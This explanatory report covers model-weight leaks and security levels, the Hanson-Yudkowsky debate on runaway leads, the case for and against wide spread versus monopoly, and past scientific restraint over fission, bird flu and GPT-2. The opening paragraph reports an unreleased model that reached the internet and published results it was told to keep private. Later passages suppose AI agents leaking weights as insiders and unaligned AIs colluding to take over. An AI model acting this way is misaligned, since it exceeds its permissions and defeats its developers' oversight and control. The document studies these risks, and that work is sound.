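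AI models can also leak information themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had got onto the internet and publicly posted benchmark results it had been told to keep private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the incident. The results were trivial compared with weights, but developers now let AI agents do much of their programming, so any agent that can reach the weights should be counted as an insider. Thousands of agents running the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so testing one thoroughly would help with all of them, but a failure that the tests miss could occur many times.

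### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways somebody might steal model weights. It then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attackers it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Does it cover insiders? | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | No | None specified |
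| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | No | None specified |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Yes | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Yes, with stricter checks | 4 |
| SL5 | Most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states | Yes, with supervised access for everyone | 8 |

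A developer could meet every requirement of SL2 and still have few defences against its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The main defence at SL3 is to reduce the number of people who can copy the weights. Researchers can still run the model and experiment on it through software that prevents them from copying the weights. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have authorisation. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Cutting the number that far would greatly reduce the chance of a leak, for the same reason that need-to-know rules do.

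At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Such a limit can still let answers through because they are tiny compared with the model. An eight-chip server that produces 2,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 8 kilobytes of text each second. If its connection were capped at that rate, copying a 600-gigabyte file would take more than two years. The experts also disagreed about these limits. Some thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

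SL5 also requires a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the developer needs one to serve customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Do developers' protections cover insiders?

In 2024, AI companies mostly did not protect their model weights well. RAND listed priority measures, such as reducing the number of authorised people and running insider-threat programmes, and found that none was in wide use, although companies could adopt all of them within a year. Ladish (2024) guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. He had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, when its security team had two part-time people. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen. He thought commercial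 incentives might take companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5, which he guessed would cost about a third of a company's budget.

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders it does not promise to stop. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it revised its security standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", the people most able to leak the weights because they have, or can request, access to the systems that process them. The protections it introduced with the model covered criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees.

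Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. SL2 as RAND defines it does not cover threats from insiders, though a company can do more than its framework recommends.

OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. According to NDTV, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026 and keeps its model weights out of the main code repository, which many employees can read. Five people familiar with the company said employees had complained for years about how much sensitive research their colleagues could see. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

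These complaints concern research ideas and code more than weights, partly because a developer can lock up one enormous file of weights without stopping its researchers from talking to one another, while restricting the sharing of ideas would slow their work. Developers are therefore probably better protected against the leak of a finished model than against a departing employee who remembers how to build one. Outsiders cannot check this, because companies keep the details of their defences secret to avoid making them easier to defeat.

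Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that it was nearly impossible for companies to guard against every insider (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024). The developers' exclusions suggest that they agree.

### What a leak adds when open models are close behind

Companies have given away far more capable models than leakers have. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and OpenAI have published the weights of large language models. Researchers say China's enthusiasm for such releases is helping it close the gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, down from its late 2024 estimate of about a year.

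A leak is less valuable when open models are close behind closed ones, because the public would soon have had something similar anyway. Suppose a closed model has a 1% chance of leaking each month and open models match it after four months. The chance that it leaks while still ahead is about 4%. Averaged over all outcomes, including those with no leak, the public gets the capability about two and a half days sooner. If open models take two years to catch up, the chance is about 21% and the average gain is about 2.7 months. A gap six times as long makes the expected gain more than 30 times as large, because a leak is more likely to happen before open models catch up and saves more time when it does.

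The gap also affects the motive to leak. An employee who believes the public should have a model has little reason to risk prison by leaking it if a Chinese company is likely to publish an equivalent within months. They might be more willing if nobody else were close to matching it.

Epoch's estimate describes general ability, but a developer may withhold a particular ability because it is dangerous. An AI that could reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen might have no open equivalent for years if makers of open models removed the relevant material from their training data. Its developer could offer everyone else a version that refused to discuss the subject, but people with the weights could remove the refusals. A leak of such a model could do great harm even if open models were only weeks behind on ordinary tasks. A leak of the full weights of Mythos in April 2026 would have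 been much more dangerous than the LLaMA leak was in 2023.

But companies may release such abilities anyway. Mistral has published the weights of Le Chonk, a trillion-parameter model it advertises as the best open model for automated programming and cybersecurity, according to The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*. Mistral presents the model as a defensive tool and considers it an advantage that no one can centrally switch off access. But attackers can also download and adapt it. Rafe Pilling, a threat analyst at the security firm Sophos, said that advanced models need monitoring and controls whichever country they come from.

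Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's ability without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers, which developers call distillation. American companies, including Anthropic, have accused Chinese developers of distilling the companies' models to produce open-weight ones, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Structured access reduces the risk of a leak but does not prevent distillation, because customers have to see the model's answers.

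### How well do these cases fit the prediction?

The three leaks of model weights confirm part of the argument. In each case somebody released the files, copies spread within days, and the developer could not get them back. People with modest equipment could use them at once. But none of the three models was powerful enough to give its owner a lasting advantage, so the leaks don't show what would happen with a technology that was.

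A hacker took NovelAI's weights, an employee of a customer leaked Miqu, and LLaMA probably came from one of the outside researchers to whom Meta had sent it. These were also not quite the people one would expect from the argument. No employee of a leading developer is publicly known to have leaked its weights. Meta and Mistral made the leaks much easier by giving copies to outsiders. A developer that sells only structured access avoids that risk, but it may still have to trust cloud companies with the weights, or large customers that insist on running the model on their own computers.

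Little suggests that fame motivated any of the three. All the leakers stayed anonymous or used a throwaway name, and none came forward to claim credit. They might have enjoyed the excitement on 4chan or Hugging Face, or thought that people should have the files. Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic" suggests someone who liked the model and wanted to share it. By contrast, if the accusations are right, the employees in court cases had a new job or a new company in mind.

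The absence of a leak from the leading developers is weak evidence that future leaks are unlikely, because four years is too short to distinguish between leak rates that imply very different risks. Suppose that, across all of these developers, 1,000 people could have copied the weights of a leading model in each of the past four years. If each had a 0.02% chance per year of publishing them, there would still be a 45% chance of seeing no leak so far. At the same rate, 1,000 insiders would have an 86% chance of producing at least one leak over the next ten years. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance would be about 4%.

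The count of thefts is much less complete than the count of public leaks. Thousands of people notice when somebody posts a leading model's weights online, so few such leaks are likely to be missing from the list. But a thief who works for a rival wants nobody to notice. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies can also keep thefts secret. A hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. OpenAI says the hacker saw only channels open to the whole company.

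Some people believe much worse leaks have already happened. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were inside both companies, according to NDTV. The report gives no evidence that anyone could check. Even if he is right, a spy who passed weights to Beijing would have ended the developer's monopoly without giving the technology to the public. But the theft would make a later public leak more likely, because a second group of insiders, whom the developer could neither choose nor watch, could then access the weights.

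## Would a leak come in time, and would wide spread be better or worse than control by one group?

A leak ends a monopoly only if it comes before the owner becomes too powerful to challenge. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued about how soon that might happen in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means an AI's sudden, rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought a lead of a week, or even a day, might be enough in some circumstances. Hanson doubted that anyone would get so far ahead.

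### Could a week's lead be enough?

Yudkowsky's post "Total Nano Domination" starts by pointing out that engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet no country or company has gained enough of an advantage from this to take over the world. One reason is that companies depend on each other. A software company with a brilliant new tool still has to buy chips from a manufacturer and electricity from a utility, and it cannot improve either itself.

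A mature nanoassembler would remove much of this dependence. It builds with atoms, so it can get perfect parts from almost any material, and it can supply its own power if it can make solar cells. Its owner could keep every improvement private and use each one to make the next. Yudkowsky imagined 100 groups racing to build self-copying machines, with one group succeeding a week before the others.

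The value of that week depends on how fast the machines double. If the leader and a follower double at the same speed, the leader stays ahead by a factor of:

2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If the machines double every day, a week's lead gives the leader 2^7 = 128 times as many machines as the follower while both have room to grow. If they double every month, the same lead gives the leader only about 17% more.

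Yudkowsky then explained why even a large advantage in factories might not bring dominance. Machines would gain the ability to copy themselves by degrees. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 90%, then 99%, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If 25 countries are racing and sharing some of their results, one country will not suddenly have self-copying machines while the others have nothing. By the time the leader's machines can copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, many other countries will have machines that copy themselves from prepared chemicals. Those countries will also still have nuclear missiles, which would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology.

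Design work would slow the leader down too. The owner of the factories couldn't govern with them alone, and would need weapons or surveillance devices that somebody would have to design and debug. Yudkowsky thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* was cautious everywhere except on debugging, where it assumed that a faulty part would fail immediately, visibly and without side effects. Programmers already control every bit in a computer, and it still takes millions of them to make computers do what people want.

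He mentioned one exception. A week might be enough if the rest of the world had already published tested designs for weapons that the new factories could build, because the leader could then skip the slowest part of the work. So people who publish designs to prevent a monopoly could help the monopolist, unless the factories spread as well.

Yudkowsky was more worried about researchers who were themselves software. He imagined countries that already had very fast computers, built with nanotechnology, racing to create "uploads", working copies of human minds on computers. Suppose that one team succeeds a day before the others and runs its uploads at 10,000 times human speed. In an hour they do about a year's research. If that research lets them run at 100,000 times human speed, they do more than ten years' research in the next hour. The leader could publish its methods so that the others could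 keep up, but it would have to trust that no recipient was hiding a trick that made its own uploads ten times as fast. The danger also depends on the order of inventions, because uploads that first ran on slow computers, at a hundredth of human speed, would give nobody a sudden advantage.

Yudkowsky's general claim was that races become less stable as a project does more of its own manufacturing and research. When a laboratory announces a battery that is 50% better, the balance of power doesn't change, because somebody still has to build a plant to make it. If every factory could rebuild itself in minutes, the same announcement could start a military crisis. Yudkowsky did not believe his upload story in detail. He expected that somebody would first use such powerful computers to create an AI with no concern for people.

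The same reasoning applies to whoever receives a leak. Yudkowsky guessed that someone given a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because computing relies on chip factories that did not exist then. Someone given a self-copying factory and a library of designs might be able to. If only one ruthless group obtained a working assembler, the leak could replace one monopolist with another.

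### Hanson's doubts about self-sufficiency

Hanson replied with extracts from *Dreams of Autarky* (economic self-sufficiency), an essay he had first written nine years earlier, in 1999. He argued that futurists habitually imagine technologies that depend far less on the rest of the world than real ones do, perhaps because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. People have become rich by specialising and trading, and he did not expect them to give that up.

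A general-purpose nanofactory would need much more than control over atoms. It would have to take any design, work out how to make it, and deal with waste, faults and quality control, all inside one device and without human help. Hanson thought this would require AI far more advanced than anything available when he wrote. He estimated that manufacturing took about 15% of GDP, and that the machines and buildings used for it took about 5%. Atomic precision alone could make only that 5% cheap, so an owner would still need other people for most of the rest.

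He was just as sceptical that one small group could improve its own technology until it took over everything. The parts of the world economy had grown together because each used advances made elsewhere, and when regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly. The world economy had been doubling about every fifteen years, and at that rate a week's lead amounts to less than a tenth of one percent of growth.

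Hanson's favourite example in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. The team had a long head start in what Hanson called the most powerful invention of the century, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need not only a few big insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

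Hanson also listed conditions that affect the size of the winner's lead, as Hanson and Yudkowsky record. The lead shrinks when competitors can see what the others are doing, use the same standards or supply one another's parts. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but the pioneers of farming and industry did not, and Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. Information can leak through conference talks and departing employees as well as stolen blueprints. If he is right, most of the secret will be out before the first assembler works, and releasing the final plans will remove only a small remaining lead.

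Hanson suspected that software might get smarter for a long time before anyone made a single program that could pass for a human in conversation. Large language models are such programs, so that doubt now looks wrong. But he has been right so far that AI developers would depend on others. The companies that train these models buy chips made largely in Taiwan, on machines from the Netherlands, and use enormous amounts of electricity that others generate.

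A company that depends on suppliers can still keep its own improvements secret while buying the best chips and reading everyone else's research. If AI systems then do more of its research, it will need fewer ideas from outside. Hanson accepted that a high degree of self-sufficiency was physically possible but doubted that the benefits would justify the cost. However, a group that wanted to rule the world might accept a cost that an ordinary business would not.

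### The race between leak and lead

Suppose that the chance of a leak is a constant 5% each month. The at-least-one formula works for months as well as for people, so the chance that the secret is out after t months is:

P = 1 − 0.95^t

| Lead time | Chance of a leak at 5% a month | Chance of a leak at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| One week | 1% | 0.2% |
| Six months | 26% | 6% |
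| One year | 46% | 11% |
| Two years | 71% | 21% |
| Five years | 95% | 45% |

If a week's lead is enough for dominance, the chance that a leak will come in time is only about 1%. If the owner needs two years, the chance rises to about 70%. For a leak within the first week to be as likely as not, the leak rate would have to be about 95% a month. The argument that a leak will come in time therefore depends on slow progress after the first success.

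A rate of 5% a month also favors the argument. With 1,000 insiders, it gives each about a 0.06% chance of releasing the secret in a year, roughly 150 times Grimes's lowest estimate. At that estimate, the chance of a leak within two years is less than 1%.

Recipients also need time to make the technology work. If this takes them d months and the owner becomes too powerful to challenge after T months, the leak has to come in the first T − d months. Suppose T is 24 months. If people who receive an assembler's plans need 18 months to build one, the chance of a leak in time falls from 71% to 26%. If they need the four years that the Soviet Union took to copy the atomic bomb, no leak can come early enough. Someone with AI model weights and a suitable server might need only days, so the chance would stay close to 71%.

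Slow progress also gives rivals time to succeed without a leak. If they have a 10% chance each month of inventing the technology independently, and the chance of a leak is 5% a month, the leak will come first only about a third of the time. A leak matters only if the owner is slow to use its advantage and its competitors are slow to catch up.

The leak rate probably would not stay constant. Insiders can release partial designs years before the first machine works, which makes a leak more likely. Human-level AI could make one less likely by letting the owner manage with fewer people. If it replaced nine-tenths of the insiders, a rate of 5% a month would fall to about 0.5%, unless the AI systems leaked the secret themselves. But employees who could see that their company was about to become unstoppable would have a stronger reason to leak.

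### Why many people fear wide spread

Bill Joy, who reportedly urged scientists at Davos to give up the most dangerous research, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could let small groups or individuals cause disasters. They would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy called the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made it worse, because a bomb explodes only once but a machine that copies itself can keep spreading.

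Joy gave the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Kaczynski was a mathematician, and Joy thought the world was lucky that he was not a molecular biologist. But building the atomic bomb took much more than knowledge, so Joy's warning applies best to technologies that do the skilled work for the user.

A more careful version came in 2019 in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, it might have turned out that a nuclear explosion required only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In Bostrom's account, such a secret would escape because some physicists work it out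 and tell their colleagues to impress them, while somebody else publishes it on principle.

Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. At present, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out secret plans or reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million.

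If one person in a million would be willing to use a weapon and 100 million people could use it, about 100 of them would be willing to. Threats of punishment would not stop them. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a particular technology would take hundreds of attackers to devastate civilisation or just one.

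The outcome also depends on how much damage one successful attempt can do. Bostrom imagines a world in which five moderately skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb with a year's work. Most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom's most general remedy for individual attackers is a government that can watch everyone closely enough to intervene in time. In his "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious activity, and officers check whatever it reports. At $140 a person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and says little about the drawbacks of such surveillance. The most obvious drawback is that the people running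 the system would have extraordinary power.

Spread can be dangerous even if only a few governments obtain the technology. A paper in the Foresight Institute's archives argues that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate, whereas self-copying factories would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable. Each side would feel pressure to start a massive military build-up first, and once their forces were close together, whoever struck first would have an advantage. Shulman (2011) describes similar pressure over AI, because a lead could become an overwhelming military advantage. A spy who gives one rival the plans may therefore start an arms race rather than restore a balance.

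Several recent writers object to both wide spread and monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists. They also expect governments to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superhuman AI, and hope this threat will deter everyone from trying. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, goes further in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He fears that human-level AI would help small groups make terrible weapons and would also concentrate power, so he wants governments to limit the computing power anyone can use. The aim is to stop anyone from building AI that combines high intelligence, broad ability and independence from human control.

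### Why others fear a monopoly more

Joy's essay also contains an argument against control by one group. It quotes a passage about a future in which a small elite controls machines that can do all work. The elite no longer needs anyone else's labour, so it could decide to exterminate everyone else. Joy first read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned only on turning the page that Kaczynski had written it. Joy thought Kaczynski's attacks were murderous and insane, but admitted he saw some merit in the reasoning.

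The passage is right that the owner of self-copying factories or human-level AI might need fewer people's consent than earlier holders of a monopoly did. Past dictators needed soldiers to obey them and workers to feed the soldiers, and either group could refuse. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, but it had few bombs and would have needed millions of people to occupy other countries.

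Early advocates of open nanotechnology had a less extreme monopoly in mind. Hughes worried about one company charging everyone else for licences, and Bruns hoped that open research would spread the benefits and improve safety. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology feared both too much control and too little. It argued that high prices or severe restrictions would leave poor people without cheap goods and encourage a black market. In 2003 its founders proposed letting people everywhere use nanofactories with built-in limits, while a central authority controlled what they could make. This form of structured access would let many people benefit without letting them all build weapons, but the public would have to trust the central authority, and a leaked design without the limits could defeat the scheme.

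*Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong post whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", describes how the AI researcher Ben Goertzel advocated complete openness when he created OpenCog, an open-source project to build human-level AI. He wanted to speed up the work of researchers who were willing to let others inspect it, even though secretive groups could also use their ideas. Yudkowsky instead suggested that his own institute should keep its designs secret to avoid helping an unsafe project. Goertzel's plan works only if an open community can stay ahead of a secret project that reads everything the community publishes and shares nothing in return.

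Current defenders of open-weight AI make similar arguments. In a 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that widely available AI would let larger actors check the power of smaller bad ones, since governments and big companies have far more computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to stop the spread of AI concentrates it in a few companies, so one failure can affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse. Zuckerberg's argument is persuasive about online fraud, where a bank can use better AI than the fraudster. It is less persuasive about pathogens, because a government can't use its extra computers to vaccinate its population immediately.

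Wide ownership may also fail to prevent the domination its supporters fear. Yudkowsky suggested that several AIs that don't care about people could compromise with one another and take over together. People who hope that many AIs will restrain one another are assuming that the owners can control them, or at least that some of the AIs care what happens to people.

### Can the fear of leaks restrain a secret project?

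*Snowdenizing UFAI* proposes using leakers to slow dangerous research. AI researchers would sign a pledge to fight unsafe projects through their employers' internal channels, with outside allies or by revealing the risks to the public. The main benefit was supposed to come from managers' fear of leaks. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, according to the post, US intelligence agencies required two people to open sensitive files together, and they probably became stricter about whom they hired. Such rules slow all work, and they could be especially damaging to a project if only a handful of people were good enough to make progress on human-level AI and many of them had signed.

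The commenters found several weaknesses. A secret project could use the list of signatories to decide whom not to hire, which would leave it with fewer people who cared about safety. A country that trusted its researchers more could also overtake one that spent its time watching them. Another commenter wrote that about five million Americans had security clearances, but guessed that only ten or twenty had leaked for ethical reasons in two decades. Even the higher figure works out to about one leak a year. Many people with clearances presumably never saw anything they would want to expose, but managers still seem to have little to fear.

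The most serious objection was that exposure could spread the dangerous work. A government might respond by hurrying its project and hiding it better, while other governments started their own. One commenter imagined ten projects, each with a 9% risk of causing human extinction, and put the total risk at 90%. If the risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%, which is still far worse than 9%. Somebody replied that the first AI to be released would prevent the others from following, so only its risk would matter. Even if that is true, the race could make the first project more reckless.

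A whistleblower can avoid some of this harm by revealing the danger without releasing the technology. For example, an employee can report that an AI failed a safety test without publishing its weights. The pledge was only to reveal risks, although news that a project is close to success also encourages rivals to try. Since January 2026, a California law has offered a safer route by protecting certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law would help much less if the secret project belonged to the government.

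One commenter suggested that people outside the field should instead promise money to anyone who suffered for exposing a dangerous project. Employers would then have no list of likely leakers. The promise might still make managers nervous, and would make it easier for a conscientious employee to resign and speak openly.

### What the dispute turns on

People who disagree about spread often disagree about how much harm one user could do. Suppose that N people hold the technology and a fraction q of them would use it to kill as many people as they could. If each of those attackers kills h people on average, despite the defences, the expected number of deaths is:

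N × q × h

If ten million people held the technology and one in a million used it to attack, there would be ten attackers. A single owner with a 10% chance of becoming a tyrant and killing a billion people would cause an expected 100 million deaths. The two risks are equal if each attacker kills ten million people. If each kills 1,000, wide spread is much safer, with 10,000 expected deaths. If each kills 100 million, wide spread is ten times as deadly as control by one owner. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the misery of living under a permanent dictatorship. Still, two people who agree on everything else could reach opposite conclusions if one expects the technology to be like a printed gun and the other expects it to be like a pandemic virus.

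Better defences reduce h. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), a reply to Joy, Kurzweil argued that the new technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were better than giving up the research. He also gave the example of computer viruses, which have done much less harm than computers have done good, because defenders kept developing new protection.

Computer security may be unusually favourable to defenders, since a company can send a repair to millions of machines within hours. Even so, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that software for finding security flaws may help attackers at first, because they need only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Later, as both sides get better at searching, defenders may find and fix nearly all the flaws before anyone can use them.

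Self-copying weapons would leave much less time to respond. If a swarm doubled every day, a ten-day delay would make it about a thousand times larger. Drexler therefore proposed "active shields", defensive machines that would be in place before an attack. But their designers would have to anticipate weapons that nobody had yet built. A shield able to stop every dangerous machine in the world could also be used to control the world.

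The timing of a leak may therefore matter as much as whether it happens. Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, or at least keeping the gap between them short. A responsible first owner could use its lead to repair software and prepare vaccines, so that a leak after two years did far less harm than one in the first month. But outsiders could not easily tell whether a secret project was building defences or preparing to take over, and in the second case a leak after two years might come too late.

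## Can scientists limit the spread by deciding what to release?

Scientists who make a dangerous discovery can keep it unpublished, publish only part of it or abandon the work. These decisions prevent open release and leave outsiders with less published research to build on, though a leaker can ignore them. Physicists, virologists, AI researchers and biologists have all tried such restraint, in one case for a few weeks and in another for six years.

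### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about nuclear explosives in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work, and the idea of scientific secrecy was alien to them.

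Once scientists knew that uranium could split, they urgently needed to know whether each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep such work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work.

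In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris. He said they might need to stop publishing and that he would send a cable if the New York physicists agreed on a plan. No cable came, and in March the French team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing independently, but it asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay its papers. Fermi disliked the delay but accepted it because the majority wanted it.

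At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, as did Niels Bohr and a competing group in Washington.

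Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. His team had also heard of a news release that wrongly implied the Washington group had already announced the same discovery. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research. One team's refusal had defeated an agreement that nearly everyone else had accepted, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

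Restraint worked much better a year later. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor in February 1940. That spring he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side, and Fermi did not publish. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would create a new element that could also split. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

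These arrangements covered only people Szilard knew about. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, closed the gap that month by asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The editors agreed, and a committee of physicists then decided which papers to withhold. Breit expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The US government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), describes the arrangement as purely voluntary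 and very successful.

Several things had changed since 1939. Germany was conquering France, so the danger no longer seemed remote. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The request now came from a committee of the National Research Council, not from a few refugees. It also went to a small number of editors, and nearly all important American physics papers had to go through them. An AI researcher today can post a paper or a model online without going through an editor.

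The effect of the secrecy is less clear. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, undermine this claim. They calculate that the best German graphite did contain too much boron, which absorbs neutrons. They also point out that Germany lacked the exceptionally pure petroleum coke from which the Americans made their graphite, and publishing Fermi's measurement would not have changed that.

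The physicists also could not hide the basic idea. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, calls it "common knowledge" in 1939 that a bomb of enormous power had come closer. When a journal suddenly stops covering a promising subject, rivals may also learn where to look. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and urged him to build a bomb. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project.

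### Bird flu, 2011–2012

Two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings without the mutations or the methods. The board could not order this, but the journals delayed the papers while officials looked for a way to send the missing details to scientists and health agencies that needed them.

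In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. The pause lasted about a year, and no laboratory is publicly known to have broken it. The attempt to withhold the details lasted only a few months, because officials never found a practical way to share them with hundreds of legitimate users while keeping them from everyone else. In February, a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu experts, favoured full publication. In March, the US board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

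The researchers waited for permission to publish, although Fouchier threatened for a time to submit his paper without the export licence that the Dutch government required. The board said it reversed its decision because the revised papers made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and because health agencies could use the list of mutations to watch for dangerous strains in wild birds and poultry. No known attack has used the papers, but that doesn't show that publication was safe, because attacks of this kind are very rare and the papers remain available.

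Even withholding the research permanently might not have kept the knowledge from spreading. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. In May 2013 a team in Harbin, China, reported that hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus could spread through the air between guinea pigs.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a version less than a tenth of the size. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calculates that the process took 264 days. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) credits OpenAI with inventing the term "staged release" for this approach, in which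 a developer publishes larger models only if it sees no serious misuse of the smaller ones.

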